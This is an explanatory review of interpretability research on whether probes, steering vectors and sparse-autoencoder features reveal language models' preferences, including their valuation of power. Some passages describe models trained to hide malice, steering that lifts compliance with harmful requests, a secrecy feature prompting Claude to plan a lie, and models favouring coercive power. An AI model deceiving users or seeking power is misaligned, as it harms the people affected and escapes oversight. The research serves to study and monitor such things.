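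Gemma can also choose without the preference vector. When the researchers removed that direction from the activations, 98 to 99 per cent of its choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The vector is therefore sufficient to force a choice but not necessary for one, presumably because other directions carry similar information. If those directions usually agree with the vector, it will predict ordinary choices well. They might disagree on an unusual option, and Gemma's choice could then differ from the one the vector predicts.

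Gilg and colleagues found no comparable steering effect in Qwen-3.5-122B. At the layer where the probe worked best, its correlation with utility was 0.946, higher than the 0.874 at the layer where they steered Gemma. Yet going from negative to positive steering changed the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Making the steering forty times stronger didn't produce a clear trend. The test was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so it can't rule out steering. Qwen-3.5-122B also sends each input through only some of its parts, a design known as a *mixture of experts*, and Gilg and colleagues cite other work in which adding a single vector has weaker effects on such models. They also mention Lu, Song and Wang, who found an axis in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B by comparing its activations on stated value judgements, and were able to control choices by steering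 along it. The weak effect may therefore be due to the larger model's design and not to the Qwen family.

Of the two models, only Gemma has passed all three tests. A probe predicts Qwen's preferences well and follows some changes in them, but nobody has shown that Qwen's choices depend on what the probe measures.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Gilg and colleagues fitted their vector to choices, so it was bound to predict some choices. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* by building vectors from stories and only afterwards comparing them with preferences. They worked at Anthropic and studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

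They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". For each, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experiences that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, skipping the opening words, where the emotion might not yet be apparent. The vector for emotion $k$ is the difference between its average and the average over all the emotions:

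$$e_k = \bar{h}_k - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar{h}_j$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common, such as the fact that they are stories. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The remaining differences among the vectors were largest along a direction running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Positions along this direction correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, for the 45 emotions in both sets.

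To measure Claude's preferences, researchers wrote 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping somebody cheat elderly people out of their savings. They asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair in both orders (64 × 63 = 4,032 questions). They then ranked the activities with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses, instead of a Thurstonian model. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and the fraud 583.

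In a separate prompt, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the strength of the emotion vectors at the words describing it. The strength of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These are only two of the 171 vectors, and the correlation for a typical vector may be weaker. The activities range from kind to criminal, so a vector that only separated harmful activities from harmless ones would also correlate with the scores.

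Steering strengthens the evidence. The researchers split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector only at the words of one half. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, these shifts would turn an even match into a 77 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of winning, respectively. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85), so the pattern doesn't depend on the choice of these two examples.

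It is less clear that the vectors encode how favourable an activity is to Claude. Adding the hostility vector to the words "format data into tables" might make the model evaluate an ordinary task as worse, or it might make the task seem hostile. The added vector was also large, at half the usual length of an activation, whereas 6 per cent was enough to change Gemma's choices almost completely. The two experiments used different models and layers, so the strengths aren't strictly comparable, but a larger vector is more likely to change how the model understands the option.

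According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, the vectors represent whichever emotion is most relevant to the current or upcoming text, so they aren't tied to any one character. While Claude writes a story, they track the emotions of the character in it. This makes it harder to infer how Claude values an option from the vectors that a description of it activates. A passage about a delighted dictator taking over a power grid might activate "blissful" because the dictator is happy, even if Claude would refuse to help him.

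The findings don't require Claude to feel anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes them as evidence for concepts of emotions and not for complete artificial emotions. A concept may be enough to predict choices. The experiment shows that representations learned from stories about other people can influence what Claude says it prefers, including among activities that weren't used to build those representations. But it measured stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and Claude didn't have to carry out the activities it picked.

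### Expecting to succeed

In reinforcement learning, "value" means expected future reward, and research on language models sometimes uses the word in that sense. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, define the value of a partly written answer $s_t$ as

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T) \mid s_t\right]$$

where $s_T$ is the finished answer and $r$ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model has written half a proof and would finish it correctly in 7 out of 10 attempts. The value at that point is 0.7.

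The researchers trained a small non-linear probe to estimate, from a model's activations, the chance that its answer would be correct. They trained the probe's estimate at each step of an answer to match its estimate at the next step, and its final estimate to match whether the answer was correct. After they discarded the inputs with the smallest weights, the probe worked about as well with less than 1 per cent of the activation's entries. They call these entries *value neurons*. A second probe predicts sudden changes in the chance of success, such as a drop when the model makes a mistake. The researchers call the entries it needs *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The two groups make up the "sparse reward subsystem" in the paper's title.

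Before a model starts writing, the value neurons predict success only moderately well. In tests on four models and two benchmarks, their average score was 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5. They still seem to matter for reasoning. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. Setting random entries to zero hardly changed its accuracy, and setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero had little effect on recall of facts. The researchers regard this as preliminary evidence, partly because the entries they chose may overlap with those that have very large activations. Removing entries with such large activations could disrupt reasoning even if they had nothing to do with value.

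Expecting to succeed at a task is different from preferring it. A model could be almost certain that it can write a convincing insult and still avoid writing one whenever it has a choice. It could also pick a famous unsolved problem over a page of easy sums. In the notation of the previous section, the chance of success might be one feature $f_i$ with weight $w_i$, which could be positive, zero or negative.

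A preference vector would be hard to tell apart from a measure of expected success on tasks where the model likes what it does well. For example, chatbots train on large amounts of mathematics, and Gemma prefers mathematics. Researchers could separate the two by offering easy and hard versions of tasks the model likes and of tasks it avoids. A measure of expected success should vary with difficulty, while a preference vector should match the model's choices. Researchers could also give the model a persona that hates mathematics, which might reverse its preference for a problem without making it worse at solving that problem.

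A probe for expected success would at most estimate the chance that a takeover of the power grid would work. That estimate is part of $P(o \mid x)$, the probability that an option leads to an outcome, and does not measure $v(o)$, how much the model favours the outcome. A high reading would be a warning about what the model can do, but the model might still not favour a takeover.

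## Do these representations carry over to topics and situations the probe was not trained on?

The correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen come from test tasks of the same kinds as the training tasks. A value probe that worked only on those kinds of tasks would not help with a different kind, such as one involving a power grid. Researchers have therefore tested probes on topics left out of the training data, on models playing other characters, and partway through conversations.

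### Leaving out a topic

Gilg and colleagues had a language model sort their tasks into 14 topics, including mathematics, coding and fiction. They trained a probe on 13 of the topics, used it to predict the utilities of tasks in the fourteenth, and repeated this, leaving out a different topic each time. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.83 in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen, so leaving a topic out of training reduced accuracy fairly little.

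The researchers pooled the predictions from all 14 rounds before calculating each correlation. The result therefore depends both on whether the probe places the left-out topic at roughly the right level relative to the others, for instance by scoring harmful requests near the bottom, and on how well it ranks the tasks within that topic. A pooled correlation can be high even if the ranking within topics is poor. For a takeover of the power grid, the topic's level probably matters more, because we want to know how the takeover compares with ordinary tasks.

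The left-out topics were new to the probe, but Gemma had already encountered them in training. The test suggests that whatever evaluation of mathematics Gemma learned lies along much the same direction as its evaluation of fiction or coding. To find out whether this also holds for an unfamiliar topic, researchers would have to leave that topic out of Gemma's own training. The topics also overlap, so a probe trained without harmful requests can still learn from related topics such as security and legal matters.

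Other probes did not carry over as well. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector's direction from Gemma's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original, but their accuracy collapsed on left-out topics, apparently because they relied on details specific to each topic. This difference became clear only when the researchers tested the probes on left-out topics. Nobody can run that test on an option that has never been offered, because there are no choices to compare the prediction with.

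In a separate check, the researchers dropped one of their five sources of tasks at a time and refitted the utilities and the probe. The resulting vector changed most without Alpaca, the standard set of instructions, turning by about 45 degrees (a cosine of 0.705, where 1 means the same direction). It changed least without BailBench, the set of harmful requests (a cosine of 0.959), but BailBench was also the smallest source. These figures measure how stable the vector is, not how well it would predict the tasks in the missing source.

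Harmful topics are also harder to test. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* repeats the procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, and finds that probes predicted safety-related topics better when they were not trained on those topics. This is probably because the model refused about a third of the harmful requests, which distorted their fitted utilities, so training on them mostly added noise. The distorted utilities also make the test less reliable, because researchers judge the probe against them.

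### How much could a description explain?

A probe could carry over between similar topics through descriptive features alone. To estimate how much these explain, the earlier write-up compares probes trained on three kinds of input, using 12 topics with one left out at a time. The first input is Gemma's activations. The second comes from the *base model*, the version of Gemma that existed before its developers trained it to follow instructions. The third is the output of a small sentence encoder. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in utilities that the predictions account for:

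| Input to the probe | Correlation on left-out topics | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| instruction-tuned Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |
| base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| small sentence encoder | 0.35 | 12% |

The last row seems to understate how much a description of the task can explain. A reader objected that an encoder with 22 million parameters was an unfair comparison for a model with 27 billion. The author, who posts as gilg_oscar, then tried an encoder with 8 billion parameters and reported that it got "almost all the way" to the base model's performance. A good description of the task thus seems to account for slightly less than 40 per cent of the variation, which is probably more than half of what the probe on instruction-tuned Gemma explains.

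This estimate could be too high because the encoder's probe may use some evaluative content. A word like "scam" both describes a request and condemns it. The estimate could also be too low if Gemma describes tasks better than the encoder does.

The gap between the two versions of Gemma is hard to interpret for a similar reason. It was largest for harmful requests, security and legal matters, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding, areas that training after the base model tends to focus on. That fits the idea that this training gave Gemma its preferences, but it may also have improved how Gemma describes such tasks. The probe also read the instruction-tuned model at the marker that opens the model's turn, but the base model at the last token of the prompt. As gilg_oscar acknowledged, later training might simply cause a model to gather information at the marker.

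The same reader suggested a cleaner test using two models, A and B, with different preferences. If a probe detects a model's own evaluations, A's activations should predict A's choices better than B's activations do. If it detects only descriptions, both models' activations should predict A's choices about equally well. Chatbots tend to have similar preferences, which makes this test difficult, but researchers can get around this by changing the preferences of a single model.

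### "You adore cheese"

The earlier write-up describes an experiment with eight subjects that were new to the probe, including cheese, gardening, astronomy and rainy weather. For each subject, the author told Gemma in one prompt that it loved the subject and in another that it hated it. The author also wrote six tasks about each subject, then measured how much each prompt changed how often Gemma chose a task and the probe's score for that task.

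On the tasks that a prompt targeted, the two changes correlated at 0.95. But a probe that got only the direction right could still score well here, because half of the prompts push the targeted tasks up and half push them down. Across all tasks, including those unrelated to the prompt, the correlation was 0.65.

New utilities fitted from Gemma's choices under the prompts barely correlated with its usual utilities (0.11). When applied to activations recorded under the same prompts, the original probe predicted the new utilities with a correlation of 0.63 and picked the preferred task in 66 per cent of pairs, which topic alone can't explain.

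As with the biographies, the probe might still have been matching tasks to stated interests. Harder versions of the experiment put two interests in conflict, for example by telling Gemma that it loves cheese but finds mathematics tedious, then offering it a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in Gemma's choices at 0.88. Gilg and colleagues argue that the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh cheese against mathematics, so the probe's score must reflect how the model resolved the conflict. This is reasonable, but a probe that added up one match and one mismatch might reproduce a good part of the result.

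### Other characters

A persona changes many preferences at once, often for tasks that do not appear in its description. Gilg and colleagues compared Gemma's default character, the Assistant, with six others, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian, and the evil persona Damien Kross. They measured each character's utilities separately and applied the probe trained on the Assistant to activations recorded while Gemma played each of the others.

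The probe predicted the preferences of all six characters better than the Assistant's own preferences did. For Damien Kross, the correlation with his utilities was +0.24 for the probe's predictions and −0.15 for the Assistant's utilities. If the probe had only learned what the Assistant likes, the two should have done about equally well, so some of what the probe reads must change with the character.

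But a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so the probe would be nearly useless for predicting what Damien Kross will pick. The earlier write-up found a correlation of −0.16 for almost the same character. The two probes differed in their training tasks and, slightly, in the layer and position they read from. If such details can reverse the sign, neither result gives much reason to trust a probe's reading of a character whose values are the opposite of the Assistant's. The earlier probe did better on milder characters, with correlations of 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive.

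The probes were also biased towards the character they were trained on. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of the six personas and applied it to the other five. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the character in the training data and at 0.43 with those of the character Gemma was playing. A probe's accuracy on its own character was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the others. Of the six, the slacker's probe was the most accurate on its own character and the least accurate on the others, while the contrarian's was the least accurate on its own character and the most accurate on the others.

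With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the probe's average correlation on personas left out of the training data from 0.49 to 0.71. Varying the persona as well as the topic is therefore a good idea when training a probe for unusual situations.

The Assistant's preference vector carried over to the six personas much better for steering choices than for predicting them. Steering both tasks with it moved the average chance of choosing the first task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. So a vector can strongly push a character's choices in a chosen direction and still poorly predict what the character would choose without steering.

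All of these personas came from prompts. Further training can change a character more permanently, and the results for characters made this way conflict. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of eleven retrained characters better than the ordinary model's preferences did. One character, trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice, had preferences that correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These results are somewhat better than they would be with a layer fixed in advance, because the researchers chose the best layer for each character.

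Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and found that value probes did not transfer between the sadist and the ordinary model. The ordinary model's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the ordinary model's. Each probe still worked on the model it came from, with correlations of 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the ordinary model. The researchers think the training may have created a partly separate set of preferences. The failure might also have something to do with Qwen, since the study of six prompted personas used Gemma. Either way, a developer who retrains a model can't assume that an old value probe still works.

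### Drift within a conversation

The character can change just because a conversation continues, without a new prompt or retraining. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma-3-27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mostly with a direction for factual accuracy. They asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, supplied each answer in turn, and trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

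The researchers then told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe began to score false answers as factual. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed. They suspected that these directions represented which answer was appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the true or ethical one. To find a more reliable direction for factual accuracy, they trained a new probe on examples from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

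That direction also reversed, though only for some questions. In one test, the researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78 per cent to zero on the chakra questions and from 99 to 95 per cent on general questions.

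The change seems to depend more on the role the model is playing than on what it has read. When two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as Gemma took each side. The direction moved much less after a science-fiction story on a similar subject. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to them.

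When a factuality probe's output reverses during a conversation, the probe is wrong, because the conversation didn't change the facts about chakras, but a preference probe's reversal might be correct, because the conversation could have changed what the model favours. Checking this would require measuring the model's choices at the same point in the conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't study preferences. There has also been little testing of how context affects the choices themselves. *How Deployment Context Reshapes Model-Level Preferences and Values* points out that earlier robustness checks mostly changed incidental things, such as syntax or option order, rather than the larger task the model was doing.

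The results on general science questions suggest that checking a probe on ordinary tasks during use can miss failures on other topics. For example, if a model has spent an hour discussing how to seize a power grid, its value probe could pass a developer's test on calendars and proofs even if the probe's reading for the power grid had reversed.

### Good, true, or simply "yes"

If a direction represents value in general, it should distinguish good from bad even among things that otherwise have little in common. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference vector on 500 true and 500 false common-sense statements that both models, Gemma and Qwen, could judge correctly. The true statements scored higher on average, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91 per cent of the time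 in Gemma and 82 per cent in Qwen.

The preference vector separated true statements from false ones without being trained on them, which is surprisingly broad transfer. This result doesn't require the model to evaluate the statements, because when they appeared as ready-made answers, the text encoder's probe separated them about as well. It could still reflect an evaluation, since an assistant that prefers honest tasks might well judge saying something true to be better than saying something false.

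Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report an even closer connection between good and true. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", recorded its activations just before it answered, and found the direction along which those activations varied most. They found a second direction in the same way by asking whether words were positive or negative, and a third by asking whether claims about alphabetical order were right or wrong. The words' positions along the first direction had a correlation of 0.96 with their positions along the second, and the alphabet claims' positions along the first had a correlation of 0.995 with their positions along the third. They call the shared direction the *valence-assent axis*, where valence means how good or bad something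 is.

The directions themselves were much less alike. Their similarity to the first was 0.56 for the words and 0.64 for the alphabet claims, where 1 would mean the same direction. Different directions can still produce the same ranking. Suppose three statements produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Ranking them by the first number gives the same order as ranking them by the second, although the two directions are at right angles. A new statement that produces (3, 1) would tie for highest on the first number and for lowest on the second. Near-perfect agreement on one set of questions therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on another, and the directions may rank never-offered options differently.

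Besides value, the three sets of questions have in common that the model was about to give either a favourable answer ("support", "positive", "right") or an unfavourable one. In seven of the eight models that Lu and colleagues tested, positions on the axis matched the model's own answers to the alphabet questions better than they matched the correct answers. Gemma-2-9B got only 51 per cent of those questions correct, yet the axis perfectly separated the cases where it answered "right" from those where it answered "wrong". The researchers conclude that the axis controls *assent*, meaning whether the model endorses or rejects a claim. When they steered along it, the model made up reasons to fit the new verdict, such as claiming that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house".

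Gilg and colleagues' preference vector might measure something similar. Adding it throughout a prompt raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless ones. This seems to reflect a general tendency to say yes or no, although that wouldn't explain why strong positive steering sometimes made Gemma turn down ordinary work as beneath it. The vector also predicts which of two tasks Gemma will choose when it would accept either.

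A probe that works across many topics could still be tracking either value or assent, because chatbots learn to endorse both what is true and what is good. Statements that are true but unwelcome, or false but welcome, would better separate the two. "The flood destroyed the only school in the village" should score low on value and high on assent if the model represents it as true, and a false report that the school survived should do the opposite. The distinction matters when researchers use the score for a description to infer the value of what it describes. A high score for a paragraph about taking over a power grid could mean that the model assigns a high value to the takeover, or only that it represents the paragraph as accurate. Researchers could check by adding obvious factual errors about power grids while leaving the offer itself unchanged. If the score fell sharply, at least part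 of the original score would have come from the paragraph's accuracy.

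## Can features for power or resources predict how a model values options that offer them?

Language models have features that respond to text about power. A researcher might hope to use them to estimate how a model would value a kind of power that nobody has held, such as control over how every later AI system is trained. In the weighted sum, power adds $w_{\text{power}} f_{\text{power}}(x)$ to the value of option $x$, and both the weight and the feature's value look measurable.

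The estimate depends on the power feature responding to the new option, because otherwise $f_{\text{power}}(x)$ is zero and power contributes nothing to the estimate. The feature also has to influence how the model values options, and the researcher has to know whether it raises or lowers those values, and by how much.

### Does the feature respond to the new option?

The best-known features of this kind come from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits each activation into a few features from a very long list:

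$$h(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $\phi_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are the direction and strength of feature $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features leave out. Training the autoencoder keeps $\varepsilon$ small while penalising large feature strengths, so most strengths end up at zero. The largest set of features had about 34 million, of which fewer than 300 were active at once on average. Nobody chose the features in advance, so the researchers worked out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it most.

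Researchers found features for influence and manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time while hiding strength, and self-improving AI. The treacherous-turn feature responded to text about a company that introduces adverts once it dominates its market, and about a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession.

Some of these features respond to things very different from the text used to find them. The autoencoder was trained only on text, so images were new to it (though not to Claude). Yet a feature for backdoors in software also responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. A feature for security flaws responded both to general discussion of such flaws and to code that contained them. A feature for power might likewise respond to control over AI training, even if the text used to find the feature never mentions such control.

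A feature for power might also fail to respond to a new kind of power. The text that activates a feature most shows what it responds to, but not what it fails to respond to. Templeton and colleagues also believe that their list of features is probably orders of magnitude short of complete, so Claude could represent a new kind of power with a feature that isn't on it. Researchers can check part of this safely by showing the model descriptions of new kinds of power and seeing which features become active. This doesn't show how strongly the features would respond if the model really had that power.

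### Does the feature influence value?

A model needs a feature for power to follow a history book, whether or not it favours anyone gaining power. For example, representing that Julius Caesar is gaining control of Rome helps it predict the next sentence about him. Templeton and colleagues expect any model trained on varied text to have such features, since that text often describes betrayals and killer robots. When they asked Claude about itself, one of the active features represented AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. They warn that this doesn't imply malicious goals, because Claude might use such a feature to explain that its training makes it harmless.

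Several of the features affect what Claude writes. When the researchers set a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed strength, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can make Claude act secretively, but not that Claude would favour the more secretive of two options.

The dot product of a preference vector $p$ with the power feature's direction, $p \cdot \phi_{\text{power}}$, gives a seemingly more direct answer in the form of a weight for power, but this weight describes only the probe. The feature's effect in later layers could be larger, smaller or absent. The weight also omits $\varepsilon$. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in Claude's activations, which could leave up to 35 per cent in $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ might contain some of what determines value.

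Later work on power has mostly studied a different quantity, the model's willingness to seek power. To build a vector for it, *DISCO* (2025) uses pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, someone offers the model a seat in the United States Senate, and it either accepts to gain influence or declines because the seat would be too much power. Both answers mention power, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel out much of that concept and leave the difference between accepting and declining. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly contrasts two instructions, one telling the model to answer as someone who wants as much power as possible and the other as someone who values humility and limited authority.

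Steering a model with a vector for power might make it accept more offers of power, but it can't show how the model's representation of power affects its evaluations without steering. The usual measurements don't show this either. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a language model scores each written answer from 0 to 10 for willingness to gain or use power, but testing what a model values would require having it choose between options.

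Steering vectors can also have opposite effects on different inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt, and these vectors often pointed in different directions. All seven types worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. A researcher who knew the average effect of a power vector could therefore still be wrong about its effect on one unusual option.

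### One feature, two signs

The stated preferences that Mazeika and colleagues collected provide evidence about the sign of the weight. They scored each of their 500 outcomes by how much personal power it would give an AI, and scored *coercive power*, which they associate with physical force, separately from *non-coercive power*. A model's *power alignment* is the correlation between these scores and the model's fitted utilities, so a positive value means that the model tends to prefer outcomes that would give it more power.

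The correlations with non-coercive power were positive. The paper's appendix calls them moderately high, but its main text calls them low. They didn't depend much on a model's capability, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (r = 0.12). Alignment with coercive power fell as MMLU scores rose (r = −0.64), and the larger models tended to be strongly against coercive power. Some models with high scores still favoured outcomes that gave them coercive power.

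If a model likes one kind of power and dislikes the other, a single feature for "power" will give the wrong sign for some options. Suppose each unit of non-coercive power adds 0.5 to an option's value and each unit of coercive power subtracts 1 (the figures are invented):

| Option | Non-coercive power | Coercive power | True value | Forecast from "power" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair a committee | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
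| run a company's technology | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| seize a power grid by force | 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 |

A researcher who saw only the first two options would give power a weight of 0.5 and predict that the model would assign a positive value to seizing the grid. More data doesn't fix this if power has only one weight. Adding a coercive option with a power of 3 and a value of −3 lowers the best-fitting weight to about 0.03, which is wrong for all four options.

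Real features can be at least this coarse. Templeton and colleagues' feature for influence and manipulation responded to people getting inside other people's heads, to advice on how to stay on your boss's radar, and to the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. A model could reasonably favour some of the things it responded to and avoid others.

Splitting power into coercive and non-coercive features would help, but the line between them isn't always clear. An operator appointed to run a power grid has non-coercive power over it, and an armed group that storms the control room has coercive power. An AI system that breaks into the grid's computers uses no physical force, so its action might not count as coercive under Mazeika and colleagues' definition, but few people would group the system with the appointed operator.

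The correlations also don't measure how much weight a model gives to power, because power comes with other things. Becoming Google's chief technology officer brings power, but also money, status and interesting work, and a model might like the outcome for any of those. Outcomes that give coercive power probably involve violence, so a model could dislike them for the harm and be indifferent to the power. If power and harm always occur together, choices alone can't show how much weight a model gives each. The power scores also describe the text of the outcomes, not the models' activations, so the study doesn't connect any internal feature for power to the utilities.

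How much power an outcome offers also depends on what someone already has. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their questions didn't specify a starting point, which left each model to assume its own. Becoming a chief technology officer would give an ordinary chatbot much more power, but it might reduce the power of a model that already ran a large company.

### Money and other resources

Resources are easier to study because they come in amounts. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first, which they interpret as indifference. When they changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, GPT-4o's stated choice changed, apparently to the money at the higher sum and the car at the lower one. This test required no access to GPT-4o's activations.

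The amount may not have a constant weight, though. For goods such as human lives, Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities often fit a logarithmic curve very well:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

If a model values $x$ dollars at $a \ln x$, every doubling adds the same value, $a \ln 2$, so going from \$10 to \$20 is worth as much to it as going from \$500,000 to \$1 million. A researcher who measured the value of one extra dollar at \$10 and applied it at \$500,000 would overestimate that dollar's value by a factor of 50,000. The forecast could still work if the model's feature for money represented the logarithm of the amount, so the researcher needs to know both how the feature's strength grows with the amount and how much weight the model gives the feature.

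How much a model values resources also depends on when they arrive. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of up to 60 months, it valued delayed money less. The value fell steeply at first and then more slowly, as it typically does for people. A weight measured on immediate payments would be too high for resources that arrive in five years.

### Power as a means

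A person who doesn't care about money may still want some to pay for an operation. A model might value power in the same way, for what it makes possible. The weight on power would then depend on the goal:

$$w_{\text{power}} = \big[P(\text{success} \mid \text{power}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no power})\big] \times v(\text{success})$$

The feature for power could have the same strength in three cases where the model values control of a large data centre differently. Suppose success at a task is worth 10 to the model. If the task is to translate a letter, the data centre might raise the chance of success from 98 to 99 per cent, which is worth 0.1. If the task is to find a new drug, it might raise the chance from 5 to 40 per cent, which is worth 3.5. If the model expects its developers to shut it down for taking the data centre, the chance of translating the letter might fall from 98 to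 60 per cent, which gives a value of −3.8.

A weight measured on ordinary tasks may therefore be weak evidence about unusual ones. Gilg and colleagues used tasks that a chatbot can do by writing text, and extra power would rarely help with those. A probe trained on such tasks could give power a weight near zero, even if the model would value power highly for a goal that required it.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value things as means to an end, using 20 small *Markov processes*, which are sets of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each had two starting states and two final ones. In one, if Bob works hard for a promotion, he has a 70 per cent chance of getting it and a 30 per cent chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't work hard, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent.

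If the starting states matter only for what they lead to, their values should be averages of the final ones:

$$V(\text{works hard}) = 0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,r_2, \qquad V(\text{doesn't}) = 0.2\,r_1 + 0.8\,r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the value of the promotion and $r_2$ the value of burning out. With $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = -2$, working hard is worth 0.8 and not working hard is worth −1.2. The starting states differ in value by 2, half the difference of 4 between the final states. The researchers looked for the final values that best reproduced a model's fitted utilities for all four states, and called the remaining error the *instrumentality loss*. The loss tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (r = −0.56).

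This pattern would appear if the models valued hard work because it leads to promotion. It could also appear if they had learned separately that people admire hard work and like promotions. Learning these separately would put the states in the right order and might make the gaps between them roughly the right size.

As a control, the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion for working hard. The loss was then much higher and no longer fell with capability, which they take as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means. The utilities do fit realistic probabilities better than unrealistic ones, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. But a model that worked out the value of hard work from the probabilities it was given should value hard work less when it makes promotion less likely, so its utilities should fit the unrealistic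 version too. If the researchers gave the models the new probabilities, the poor fit suggests that the utilities reflect fixed associations learned from text. If they changed only the probabilities used in the fit, the control doesn't test whether models adjust to new information.

The test also keeps the goal fixed. To find out whether a model values power as a means, researchers could offer it the same data centre while it works on tasks that need a lot of computing and tasks that need almost none. A model that values power for its own sake should value the data centre about equally in both cases, while one that values power as a means should value the data centre mainly for the demanding tasks.

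### Changing the feature and watching the choice

The most direct way to measure the weight is to change the power feature while the model processes an option, then see what happens to the probe's reading and to the choice. Researchers would show the model two options and change the activations only at the words of one:

$$h' = h + c\,\phi_{\text{power}} \quad \text{(adding power)}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha_{\text{power}}\,\phi_{\text{power}} \quad \text{(removing it)}$$

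At the layer and words where the vector is added, the probe's output changes by exactly $c\,(p \cdot \phi_{\text{power}})$ whatever the network does afterwards, so this change is not evidence about the model. Reading the same words at a later layer only partly solves the problem, because each layer passes on much of what it receives. It is better to read the probe at the end of the prompt, where its output can change only if the network has carried the effect there. Dividing that change by $c$ gives an estimate of the weight.

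If the probe's reading and the model's choice change together, the feature influences value, and the experiment shows the direction and approximate size of that influence for those options. If the choice changes but the reading doesn't, power affects the model by a route the probe can't detect, and a reassuring reading would be misleading. If only the reading changes, that suggests the probe responds to power but the choice doesn't depend on it. If removing the feature changes nothing, other features may carry the same information, as seems to have happened when Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma.

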